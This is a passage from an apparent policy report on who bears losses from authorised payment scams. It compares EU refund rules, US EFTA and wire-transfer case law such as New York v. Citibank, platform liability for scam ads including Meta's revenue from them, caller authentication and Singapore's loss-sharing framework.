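Article 83 requires the sender's bank to monitor transactions for fraud before it carries out a payment, and the receiver's bank to do so before it makes the money available. If the mother's bank can't show her evidence that both did this, it must refund her, whoever the caller pretended to be. Most banks will have the records, so the provision seems more likely to help her if a bank had no working system than if its system checked the payment and let it through. Still, she can ask for specific evidence, and the burden of proof is on the banks.

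The mother might benefit most from a payment limit she had set beforehand. Article 51 requires banks to let customers limit the size of their payments. If a customer raises the limit online or by phone, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has changed or switched off that delay. With a limit of €2,000, the mother could not have sent the equivalent of £6,000 until long after the caller's one-hour deadline, and by then she would probably have reached her daughter. This protects only people who set a low limit and keep the delay, and those who have never worried about fraud may do neither.

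The mother will probably get no refund under the new law unless the account was already known to be suspicious or one of the banks failed to run its checks.

### Making platforms repay banks

Article 78 lets payment firms claim compensation from hosting services, such as social media platforms, for refunds that result from illegal content the services store for their users. The claim applies only if the host has lost its protection under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries. That act shields a host from liability for a user's illegal content if the host doesn't know about it or removes it promptly after finding out.

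The payment firm would have to show that the content was illegal, that the platform knew about it or was aware of facts that made the illegality obvious, and that the platform failed to remove it promptly. It would also have to connect the content to the payment. The regulation places the burden of proof on payment firms in their disputes with customers but has no similar provision for platforms in their disputes with payment firms, so a court would presumably expect the payment firm to prove its case. The platform holds much of the evidence, such as records of when other people reported the same page.

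Suppose criminals post a page that imitates a bank, and it deceives one customer on Monday and another on Thursday. The bank reports the page on Tuesday, as the regulation requires it to do without undue delay, but the platform leaves the page up until Friday. The bank has a good claim against the platform for Thursday's refund, but none for Monday's unless the platform already knew about the page. If a customer paid on Tuesday evening, the bank and the platform would argue about what counts as prompt, because neither law sets a deadline in hours.

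This follows the principle in loss-allocation theory that liability should depend on whether a party took a specified precaution. The precaution here is modest, since a platform that waits for reports and acts on them quickly owes nothing, even if the criminals put up a new page the next day. The Digital Services Act also rules out a general obligation to monitor users' posts, so a bank can't base its claim only on the platform's failure to look. Banks can strengthen their position by applying to become trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must handle first.

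The claim is a poor fit for private communications. A phone network carrying a live voice stores no content to take down, and Article 78 names only hosting services, which the regulation treats separately from communications services. Private messages are a less clear case because the messaging company may store them. If a message is encrypted, however, the company may be unable to read it and would then usually learn of the fraud only from the recipient, when the money may already be gone.

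The daughter's video doesn't help either, since it is her own lawful content. The recourse claim also covers only refunds for unauthorised payments or for payments to a fake bank. If the mother's bank had to refund her because it failed to suspend the transfer, it couldn't recover that money from a platform under this article. If it refunded nothing, it would have nothing to recover. The article gives the mother no claim of her own.

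Phone and messaging companies must take measures against impersonation fraud, including faked caller numbers. This duty covers criminals who pose as a victim's daughter as well as those who pose as a bank. But the regulation doesn't require the companies to compensate victims if they breach it, and the recitals rule out indiscriminate monitoring of what people say or write.

### Checks on financial advertisers

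Because some of the largest scams start with an advertisement for an investment, Article 59b requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to check who is advertising financial services. They must ask each advertiser for an authorisation or registration number, or other information showing that it is an authorised provider or acts for one. Before the advertisement runs, they must make best efforts to assess whether that information is reliable, for instance by consulting public registers. If an advertiser supplies nothing, they must refuse the advertisement.

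This should stop criminals who invent a company and can't produce a number. It may not stop those who copy a real firm's number, because the platform must check further only as far as automated tools allow, and the advertiser alone is responsible for accuracy. Criminals can also advertise something that doesn't look like a financial service, such as a free course, and bring up the investment later in a private chat. The article doesn't cover ordinary posts or smaller platforms.

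Under the new law, a bank normally owes no refund to a customer who sends money to a fake investment firm, because she authorised the payment and the criminal wasn't posing as a bank. The bank therefore has no refund to reclaim from the platform. Enforcement will depend on public authorities, which are already acting under existing law. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

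### Should the refund right be wider?

The recitals justify the narrow scope on the grounds that refunding every fraudulent payment would be very expensive for payment firms and might make customers less vigilant. The cost argument is serious. In Britain in 2025, criminals who posed as police or bank staff accounted for less than a tenth of the losses from authorised payment scams. If the mix of fraud in the EU is similar, a refund right for all such scams would cover more than ten times as much money as Article 59 does. A consumer advocate could cite the same figure to show how many victims the law leaves out.

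Moral hazard is a weaker reason to exclude the mother. A frightened parent isn't thinking about refunds, and the limited British evidence shows no sign that compulsory refunds made customers careless.

Banks have a better argument when they say they should be responsible only for what they control, since they can't secure a phone call between a mother and her daughter. They can, however, watch for copies of their websites and warn customers in their apps that a call isn't genuine. Article 59 requires safeguards of this kind, and a duty to refund gives banks a reason to make them work.

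But a bank can also stop a fraud at the moment of payment, when the two cases look much the same because in both a customer suddenly sends a large sum to an unfamiliar account. Software that can detect one can often detect the other. Banks don't fully control their own phone numbers either, since phone networks carry the faked calls, and a bank that refunds a victim has no recourse claim against the network. So control is a better argument for making banks pay for fake bank calls than for limiting their liability to those calls.

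The excluded frauds are also common enough to matter. According to The Portugal Brief, Portuguese police have warned that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts have nearly tripled since September. Criminals use these accounts to ask the owner's family for money.

Platforms can object that they didn't commit the fraud and that the threat of having to reimburse banks will lead them to delete lawful content whenever a bank complains. That risk is real, because a platform loses almost nothing by deleting a small lender's honest page but could owe a great deal if it leaves up a fraudulent one. The regulation limits the risk by letting banks claim only for illegal content that the platform knew about. Banks can reply that this makes the claim too weak, since they still bear the cost of every fraud that happens before somebody complains.

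According to one recital, member states should be able to give payers more generous refund rights than the regulation does. But the recital mainly concerns payments that a shop or other payee initiates, such as direct debits, so it is a weak basis for a national rule on refunds for people deceived by scammers impersonating their relatives.

The law will produce better data, which could inform a later revision. Payment firms will have to report how many fraudulent payments they refund, how many refunds they refuse, and their reasons for refusing, such as fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank will publish the totals each year. The banking authority still has to draft the detailed reporting standards. Unless those standards also require firms to report whom the criminal impersonated, the totals won't show how many people lost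 money to a criminal posing as their son or daughter.

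## Who pays for a scam payment in the United States?

In the United States, no federal law gives scam victims a right to a refund if they sent the money themselves, whoever the caller pretended to be. The EU's new law will protect victims whose caller poses as their bank, but Americans in that position have to hope for a voluntary refund or sue under state law. If the criminal makes the transfer, US federal law usually puts nearly all the loss on the victim's bank, even if the victim was careless.

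### Two laws for two kinds of transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts, including card payments, cash machine withdrawals and payments through apps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules, called Regulation E. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

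The federal judge Oetken (2025) explains in *Opinion and Order* how the act divides the loss. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. If she takes longer, her share can rise to $500, and after 60 days it has no limit. She bears any loss above $50 only if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented it.

A bank can't make a customer pay more because she was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. A national commission had recommended making customers liable for certain kinds of negligence, but Congress rejected the idea. The EFTA is therefore stricter on banks than EU law, under which a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss.

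Wire transfers, which people use for large sums such as house purchases, have traditionally come under a different law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A customer who orders a wire has to pay for it. If a thief ordered it, the bank normally bears the loss, but it can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, and the bank followed it in good faith. Banks therefore have good reason to document their procedures and follow them consistently, as Clarkston advises in *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks*.

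Neither law helps the mother. Suppose she sends $8,000 (about £6,000) through Zelle, a payment network built into many American banks' apps. The EFTA covers the payment, but it isn't unauthorised, because she initiated it. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a guide for bank staff, treats a payment as authorised if the customer pressed "send", even if someone tricked her. If she sends a wire instead, Article 4A leaves her with the loss because she gave the order. A poor security procedure wouldn't change that, since even a good one would have confirmed that the order came from her.

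Article 4A might help the victim if the name she entered didn't match the account number. A receiving bank can generally rely on the number alone, but not if it knows the name belongs to somebody else. This doesn't help her if the caller gave her the mule's real name.

Regulation E does protect some people who make a payment themselves. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary on the rules, a transfer at a cash machine is unauthorised if someone forced the customer to make it. So the mother could recover money that a robber forced her to withdraw, but not money she sent to a caller who convinced her that her daughter was badly hurt. She is no more to blame in the second case, so a better reason for the distinction is probably cost, because robberies at cash machines are rare and withdrawal limits keep the losses small.

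### If the caller gets her code instead

Suppose the fake daughter asks the mother to read out a security code, and the criminal uses it to send the $8,000 through Zelle. The CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised in a nearly identical example, where the caller poses as the customer's bank. If the mother reports it the next morning, she loses at most $50 and her bank bears the rest. The bank must start investigating when she phones, without waiting for paperwork. Once it finds that the transfer was unauthorised, it has one business day to correct the error.

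Her bank might cite another part of the commentary. A customer who gives a relative her card or code to make transfers is fully liable if the relative takes more than they agreed. But the mother gave her code to a criminal imitating a relative. The CFPB says that someone who hands over access because of fraud has not "furnished" it, so this exception shouldn't apply.

| What happens | Zelle or another transfer under the EFTA | Online wire transfer |
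|---|---|---|
| The mother sends the money | No federal right to a refund | No right to a refund unless a rule such as the one on mismatched names applies |
| The caller gets her code and sends the money | Refund of all but $50 at most, if she reports it promptly | Disputed: courts disagree about whether the EFTA or Article 4A applies |

Banks constantly tell customers never to share a code, yet a customer who shares one with a thief gets her money back, while a customer who keeps her code secret but sends the thief the money herself does not. Whether a victim gets a refund can also depend on which payment system the thief chooses.

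### New York v. Citibank

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank in January 2024 over thefts by online wire. The complaint describes ten victims. Typically, a thief gets into a customer's online account, sometimes combines the customer's savings, and wires tens of thousands of dollars to an account the thief controls elsewhere. CBS News' *Citibank failed to protect customers from fraud, New York alleges* describes a woman who lost $40,000 after receiving a text message.

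The state also alleges that Citibank handled victims badly afterwards. Staff locked their accounts and told them to visit a branch, which gave the thieves hours or days to move the money. The bank wouldn't investigate until victims had signed a notarised affidavit, and it often used details from the affidavit to reject the claim. Some victims waited 30 to 60 days for a form letter that explained the rejection in a sentence or two. The state hasn't yet had to prove any of this, because Citibank asked the court to dismiss the case, and a judge deciding that request assumes that the alleged facts are true.

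Citibank argued that the EFTA doesn't apply to wires. The act excludes transfers "made by a financial institution on behalf of a consumer" through a service that moves money between banks and isn't designed mainly for consumers. New York replied that an online wire consists of three transfers. The customer's bank takes money from her account, the banks settle with each other over the wire network, and the recipient's bank pays the recipient. On this view, the exclusion covers only the settlement between banks, so the EFTA still protects the customer against the debit from her account when a thief orders a wire.

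Oetken agreed with New York on 21 January 2025. He noted that the exclusion says "transfer", not "wire transfer", and that the same sentence uses "transfer" for movements inside the wire network, which consumers can't enter. He also thought that a thief who orders a wire isn't a bank acting on the customer's behalf. In his view, this reading fitted the act's purpose, because Congress had worried that people would fall victim to fraud through technology they didn't understand and had decided that banks were better placed to carry the risk.

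The ruling also covers transfers that thieves make between a victim's own accounts before ordering the wire. Citibank said that a customer loses nothing when her savings move to her current account. Oetken answered that gathering her money for a thief brings her no benefit. He dismissed some of the state's other claims, including one under Article 4A. But he let the state argue that Citibank had misled victims about their rights, for instance by telling them that their carelessness disqualified them from a refund.

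Citibank replies that an exclusion covering only the settlement between banks would exclude something the EFTA never covered, because that step doesn't touch a consumer's account. This is a strong argument, and Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*, a law firm's account of the appeal, sets it out with the bank's others. Oetken suggested that Congress may have wanted to make sure the wire networks stayed outside the act, and that legislators sometimes add words they don't need. Both explanations are possible, but this is the weakest part of his ruling.

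The bank's argument from later history is less convincing. In 2010 Congress extended some EFTA protections to money that consumers send abroad, and Citibank says this would have been unnecessary if the act already covered consumer wires. But the 2010 law also protects people who pay for a transfer in cash, so it had a purpose either way. Citibank can also point to decades of guidance in which regulators treated consumer wires as an Article 4A matter. Oetken gave the guidance little weight because most of it came long after Congress passed the act.

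A federal court in South Carolina followed Oetken, but one in California refused to in March 2026, partly because his reading would leave the exclusion with no effect. Two federal appeals courts had earlier treated wires as exempt, although neither had ruled on the argument that a wire is three transfers. The CFPB filed a statement supporting New York in May 2024, but later changed its position and asked to withdraw the statement in its *Motion to Withdraw Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Statement of Interest*.

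Oetken allowed Citibank to appeal before trial. Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025) reports that he didn't expect the bank to win but thought its arguments deserved serious consideration. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard the case on 6 April 2026. The judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). However, judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result. The court had not ruled by 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) forecast a decision later in the year.

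A win for New York would help the mother only if the caller had stolen her code and ordered a wire transfer himself, because a transfer she ordered would be authorised under either law.

### The case against Zelle's operator

New York's second case does concern payments that customers made themselves. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that the attorney general accuses Early Warning Services, the bank-owned company that runs Zelle, of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. The state alleges that the company knew for years that criminals were using the network, failed to adopt available safeguards, supervised its member banks poorly and still advertised Zelle as safe and secure.

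This case relies on New York's general laws against fraud and deceptive business practices, so it avoids the EFTA's distinction between authorised and unauthorised transfers. Early Warning argued that it only runs a network and can't be responsible for what criminals do on it. On 20 July 2026 a state judge, Phaedra Perry-Bond, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the state had alleged misconduct by the company itself in how it designed, ran and marketed the service, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). Like Oetken, she has not decided whether the allegations are true.

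The CFPB sued Early Warning and three of the banks that own it. It dropped the case in March 2025 "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. New York then sued, making many of the same allegations.

The advertising claims may be harder to win than the early ruling suggests. In the Citibank case, Oetken applied the same New York laws and dismissed the complaint about the bank's general promises of security. He called them puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. A state court doesn't have to follow him, but "safe and secure" sounds much like the slogans he rejected. New York will have a better chance if it shows that Early Warning knew how much fraud there was and hid it, or turned down a safeguard that would have worked.

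A network operator is a sensible defendant in one respect, because it can require a safeguard from every member bank, while a single bank can't control how carefully the others check their account holders. Loss allocation theory also supports making a party pay for leaving out a specific precaution. But nobody specified the precautions for Zelle in advance, so a court would have to decide years later what the company should have done. A win for the state wouldn't give the mother an individual right to a refund, though she might receive something if the court ordered payments to victims and her transfer qualified.

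### Suing a bank for ignoring warning signs

Victims can also sue their own banks under state law. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost about $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has allowed his lawsuit to proceed (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). The UK Supreme Court accepted a position similar to PNC's in *Philipp v Barclays*.

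Others have lost at the same stage. A Texas man accused Citibank of ignoring red flags while scammers he met through a social media romance took nearly $4 million from his family's trusts. A federal judge in New York dismissed his suit, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. Two outcomes don't establish a trend, and a plaintiff whose case is allowed to continue may still recover nothing.

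The mother's claim would be weaker than Maas's. She made one payment, through an app, within an hour, and she would have to persuade a court that her bank owed her a duty to question it. She would also need a lawyer, whose bill could easily exceed the $8,000 in dispute. State-law claims like this are practical mainly for people who have lost a lot of money.

### Voluntary refunds and stalled bills

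Private rules can give customers more protection than Regulation E does, but not less. Since June 2023, Early Warning has required the banks on its network to refund some victims of impostor scams. When the policy became public, the company said it covered criminals who pose as a bank, a government agency or a business the customer already deals with. This coverage is wider than the EU's refund right, but it still excludes a criminal who poses as the customer's daughter. A network's policy also protects customers less securely than a statute, because the company can change it.

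Some members of Congress have tried to turn such refunds into a right. In August 2024, Democrats in both houses introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the EFTA to payments that a criminal tricks a customer into making and split the loss between the sending and receiving banks. The bill would have covered the mother. It lapsed in January 2025 without passing.

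Politics since then has favoured the banks. *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to shift losses from authorised scams onto banks. It instead backed letting banks wait longer before an account holder can use incoming funds. The mule account in the running example was empty by evening, so even a one-day hold could have saved the $8,000, provided that the rule covered the kind of transfer the victim used and she reported the fraud in time. Honest people would have to wait longer for their money. Bills that the present Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will also lapse.

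### Should a bank pay when it did nothing wrong?

Banks and their allies object to paying for frauds they didn't cause. Solveig Singleton of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* (2026) that consumer protection law should protect people from bad actors. The post discusses a recent EFTA case about whether a bank must cover the loss, even if it was not at fault, when a scammer tricks a customer into giving access to the customer's accounts.

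This objection goes beyond opposing new refund rights, because making fault the test would also remove protection customers have now. The CFPB already treats a transfer as unauthorised if it was made with access obtained by deception, and Congress decided in 1978 that the bank's share of such losses wouldn't depend on anyone's negligence.

Singleton (2026), in *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, also wants phone companies, social media platforms and the police to work with banks against scams, and warns against scapegoating banks and payment services that are not at fault. That is fair in the mother's case, in which a phone network carried the call and her bank never heard it. Singleton favours existing laws and institutions over new rules, and asks the government to respect constitutional privacy rights when firms share data with the police. None of this rules out making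 a bank pay when it missed something it should have caught.

Trade associations for banks and credit unions make a more practical argument. They filed a joint brief supporting Citibank in November 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025). Bachman's *Banks Say Court's 'Novel' Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business* (2025) reported banks' warnings that Oetken's reading could force costly changes or lead them to restrict consumers' access to wires. Banks also say that people use wires because the payments are fast and final, and that a right to reverse them would undermine both qualities.

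The warning about access fits the theory of gatekeeper liability, since a bank that must refund every fraudulent wire in full has a reason to turn away customers who look risky. It could instead raise its fee to spread the loss, or check more wires to reduce it.

Consumer advocates answer that the customer isn't at fault either, and that a bank can do more than she can to prevent the next fraud. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income people, has long urged Congress to protect people tricked into sending money and to make the bank that holds the scammer's account share the loss. That bank chose to open the account and can monitor the money passing through it, so the objection to liability without fault is weaker for it than for the mother's own bank.

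Experience supports the advocates on some points. Banks have borne most losses from unauthorised transfers since 1978, and they still offer electronic payments. According to New York's complaint, as many as 87% of American adults bank mainly online or by phone. Britain's refund rule also led firms to look harder for mule accounts without raising the total amount refunded.

The British result may not apply to the US. A few large banks dominate the UK market, while the US has thousands of banks and credit unions, many of them small. Fraud-detection software costs a small bank more per customer, and a single loss the size of Maas's could seriously damage it. Congress could limit that risk by capping refunds, as the UK does. The UK's cap of £85,000 would still cover the mother's loss in full.

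## What do platforms and phone networks owe?

American banks object to refunding frauds that started on somebody else's service. In the running example, the criminal needed both the daughter's video, which a social media platform hosted, and the call, which a phone network carried. Platforms often carry the scam itself too, as a post, a message or a paid advertisement. Data protection law governs what a platform does with the video, other laws deal with the scams it carries, and telecoms rules cover the call.

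### Protecting public data from bulk copying

Scraping means copying data from websites automatically and in bulk. The GDPR and its UK version protect personal data even when the person has made it public, so a platform has to consider scrapers when it designs its service. Its default settings must not open someone's data to an unlimited audience without that person's involvement. In August 2023 the UK's data protection regulator and 11 counterparts abroad told social media companies that they must guard against unlawful scraping. The regulators suggested measures such as limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day.

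The leading case concerns a Facebook tool that let people upload their phone's address book and showed them the profile that matched each number. Scrapers uploaded huge lists of possible numbers and recorded the matches. This worked even for people who had hidden their number on their profile, because a separate setting, on by default, let anyone look them up by number. By 2021 a file on about 533 million users was circulating online. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, Facebook's owner, because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million for designing these features with too little protection, and none of the money went to users.

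A user sued Meta in Germany over a data leak. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR allows compensation for losing control of one's data, even briefly and without proof that anyone misused it. The court suggested that about €100 would be enough for such a loss, and it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Meta had broken the law. It also let the user seek a ruling that Meta must cover any losses the leak causes later.

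British courts are less generous to claimants. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused compensation under an older data protection act for merely losing control of personal data, so claimants generally have to show financial loss or distress. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2025 that the distress need not be serious, but a fear of misuse must be well founded.

The daughter would get little from these cases. She chose to make her video public, and even excellent defences against scraping wouldn't have stopped a criminal from downloading one clip. She would have a better claim if she had been a teenager whose account the platform had made public by default. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million in September 2023 partly for such settings. If a platform had let someone copy millions of videos unhindered, including hers, she might recover about €100, but the clone would still exist.

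Her mother's claim could be worth more. The criminal needed her phone number, and the Facebook file linked numbers to names. If her details were in it, she could argue that Meta's failure led to her £6,000 loss. But she would have to prove that the criminal got her number from that file rather than from a data broker or another leak, and unless the police catch him, she has almost no way to find out.

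### Posts and advertisements in the UK and the EU

In Britain, a platform's duties depend on whether the criminal paid it to carry the scam. The Online Safety Act 2023 lists fraud among its priority offences. According to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), services must prevent people from encountering other users' fraudulent posts, swiftly remove any that appear, and manage the risk that their service helps fraudsters. Those duties have applied since March 2025, but the duties on paid advertisements are not yet in force.

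Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator that enforces the act, published a draft code on advertisements in July. It would apply to the largest social media services and to search engines with more than 7 million British users. They would have to check that people who open an advertising account work for the business they name, and that anyone advertising investments or banking is legally allowed to. They would also have to ban advertisers who post scams and stop them from coming back.

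Under proposals in Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026), platforms that offer advertisers generative AI tools for making advertisements would have to test whether criminals can use them to make scams. Ofcom found that no major platform has all the measures it proposes in place. It plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament must then approve the code. After that, a platform that falls short could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

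The act gives victims no right to compensation from the platform. It also leaves out emails, text messages and live voice calls between two people. If the criminal had used the cloned voice in a WhatsApp call, the fraud duties wouldn't apply to what he said, though they would if he had sent the same words as a recorded voice message.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers both posts and advertisements. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, and if the notice is sufficiently precise, the platform is treated as knowing about the content and can lose its protection from liability. Very large platforms must also assess every year how their services spread illegal content and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaching the act, and is already pursuing Meta over scam advertisements.

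Unlike the British act, the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for damage from a platform's breach. A victim of a scam advertisement would have to show which duty the platform broke and that obeying it would have prevented her loss. That is difficult for one person to prove, which is partly why the EU's new recourse claim for banks matters.

Data protection law may demand more of platforms than either act. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a false advertisement for sexual services that used a woman's photographs and phone number on a Romanian online marketplace. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held the marketplace jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and said it could not rely on the immunity for hosts. Because the data were sensitive, the site should have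 checked before publication that the advertiser was the woman herself or had her consent. A fake investment advertisement with a broadcaster's face usually contains nothing so sensitive, and it is unclear how much checking the law requires for such advertisements.

### Section 230

Section 230 of America's Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Unlike a European host, an American platform generally keeps this protection even after it learns that content is illegal. Courts have applied the section to paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts.

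Section 230 does not block every claim against a platform. In *Calise v. Meta*, two people cheated by Facebook advertisers argued that Meta had promised in its terms of service to act against fraudulent advertisements. In June 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states let them sue for breach of contract, because that claim rested on Meta's own promise, but held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim. Platforms could respond to such rulings by promising users less.

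Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta in California over advertisements that used his likeness to sell fake investments. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. Section 230 protects a company only for content that others create, and Meta's tools may have helped create these advertisements. The argument that a platform helped create an advertisement will become stronger as platforms offer AI that writes the text and alters the pictures. But Forrest is the person impersonated, so a win would compensate him and not the investors who lost money. *Deepfake financial fraud*, a policy brief that compares about 15 jurisdictions, treats the fact that he had to sue in California as a sign that Section 230 in effect applies American liability rules to the rest of the world.

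The SCAM Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in 2026, would require platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. Another bipartisan bill in Congress would repeal Section 230 after a delay. Both face the same January deadline as the bills on payment scams.

### Scam advertising and Meta's revenue

Platforms would need fewer legal duties if fighting scams were already in their commercial interest. The best evidence on this comes from internal Meta documents, which Jeff Horwitz described in a November 2025 Reuters article (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a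 day. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents present a selective view and the 10% estimate was rough, included many legitimate advertisements and was too high. He declined to give a corrected figure.

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. At 95%, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business. This threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. That may be roughly true for Meta's own profits, since a banned advertiser stops paying and a defrauded user usually costs the company nothing, but it is very unlikely to be true once the victims' losses are counted.

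Below the threshold, Meta charges suspected fraudsters more to win an advertising auction. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. The policy probably reduces the number of scam advertisements people see, but Meta earns more from each one it still shows.

Meta's staff weighed enforcement against the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while scam advertisements that posed a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, leadership decided to act only when regulators were about to, but Stone denies that this was company policy. In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspect advertisers couldn't take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a projection and wasn't a hard limit.

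A second Reuters report, from December 2025, shows that a determined effort could reduce banned advertising on Meta's platforms. In 2024 about 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

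The documents may well be unrepresentative, and Meta says that users' reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% over 18 months. But the numbers are the company's own, and it behaves as liability theory predicts a firm will when it bears little of the loss. Larger penalties could change its calculation. If $16 billion is a tenth of Meta's revenue, the maximum fine would be about $16 billion in Britain and nearly $10 billion under the Digital Services Act. Either would exceed Meta's annual income from the most suspicious advertisements, although regulators seldom impose the maximum.

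According to The Payments Association's *The new origin of APP fraud*, Meta's products were linked to 54% of payment scam cases in 2023 but only 18% of the money lost. Reuters instead reports that a British regulator linked them to 54% of losses. The association represents payment firms, which want platforms to carry more of the cost, so it had no reason to understate Meta's share.

Platforms also carry fraud outside paid advertising. In October 2024 criminals took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used her name to promote a cryptocurrency investment. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. By then a former colleague who trusted her had lost C$40,000, and the criminals had defrauded at least four other people she knew from the military. In the EU, Meta would probably have lost its immunity from liability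 for the later losses because the reports had alerted it to the fraud. In the US, Section 230 would probably have protected it throughout.

### What a phone network can check

A phone network can check the number used for the mother's call, though it doesn't listen to the call itself. Since 2021 the US has required most operators to use caller authentication. The operator where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. The highest grade means the operator knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. The lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving operator verifies the signature and can label or block a suspicious call.

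Call authentication would help if the criminal faked the daughter's number, because no honest operator would vouch for the call. But if he called from a number he had rented in the ordinary way, the call could get the highest grade even though the voice was fake.

Operators can also get the grade wrong. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls the highest grade, and it later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator.

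In February 2024, the FCC responded to the Biden calls by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law bans most calls with artificial or recorded voices unless the recipient has agreed to them, and lets recipients sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If the mother could find the criminal, she could sue him, but only for a fraction of what she lost. She normally couldn't sue the network, because the law applies to whoever makes a call, not to a company that carries it. The ruling has also carried less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act.

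Calls from abroad are harder to check. A foreign operator may not sign them, and older equipment drops the signature in transit. A country can require its networks to block foreign calls that display domestic numbers, as Britain does for landline numbers. Doing the same for mobile numbers would stop some impostors, but it would also block a real daughter calling home after an accident in Spain. To avoid that, networks have to check whether her phone is actually abroad, which requires operators to cooperate.

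Ofcom decided in 2024 not to introduce American-style authentication for the time being. Instead, the main British networks signed a voluntary charter with the government in November 2025. A year later, the Home Office (2026) announced that they had blocked over a billion scam calls and messages. They now use AI to detect scam calls and are getting better at tracing call centres overseas. The total doesn't show how many calls got through, or whether criminals made more calls to compensate. In the same announcement, the government reported more than 15,000 cases so far in 2026 of criminals posing as mobile phone companies, up 85% on 2025.

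Criminals can also avoid the phone network. If the caller uses WhatsApp, the mobile operator sees only encrypted data. If he has taken over the daughter's account, the call comes from that account, so the mother can't detect the fraud by checking the number.

### Singapore puts the loss on one firm at a time

Singapore makes phone companies pay for some fraud. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines in force since 16 December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order (Tham, 2024, *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*). A bank or e-wallet company that has failed in any of its five duties bears the whole loss. If it has met all five, a phone company that has failed in any of its three duties bears the whole loss instead. If both have met their duties, the customer bears it.

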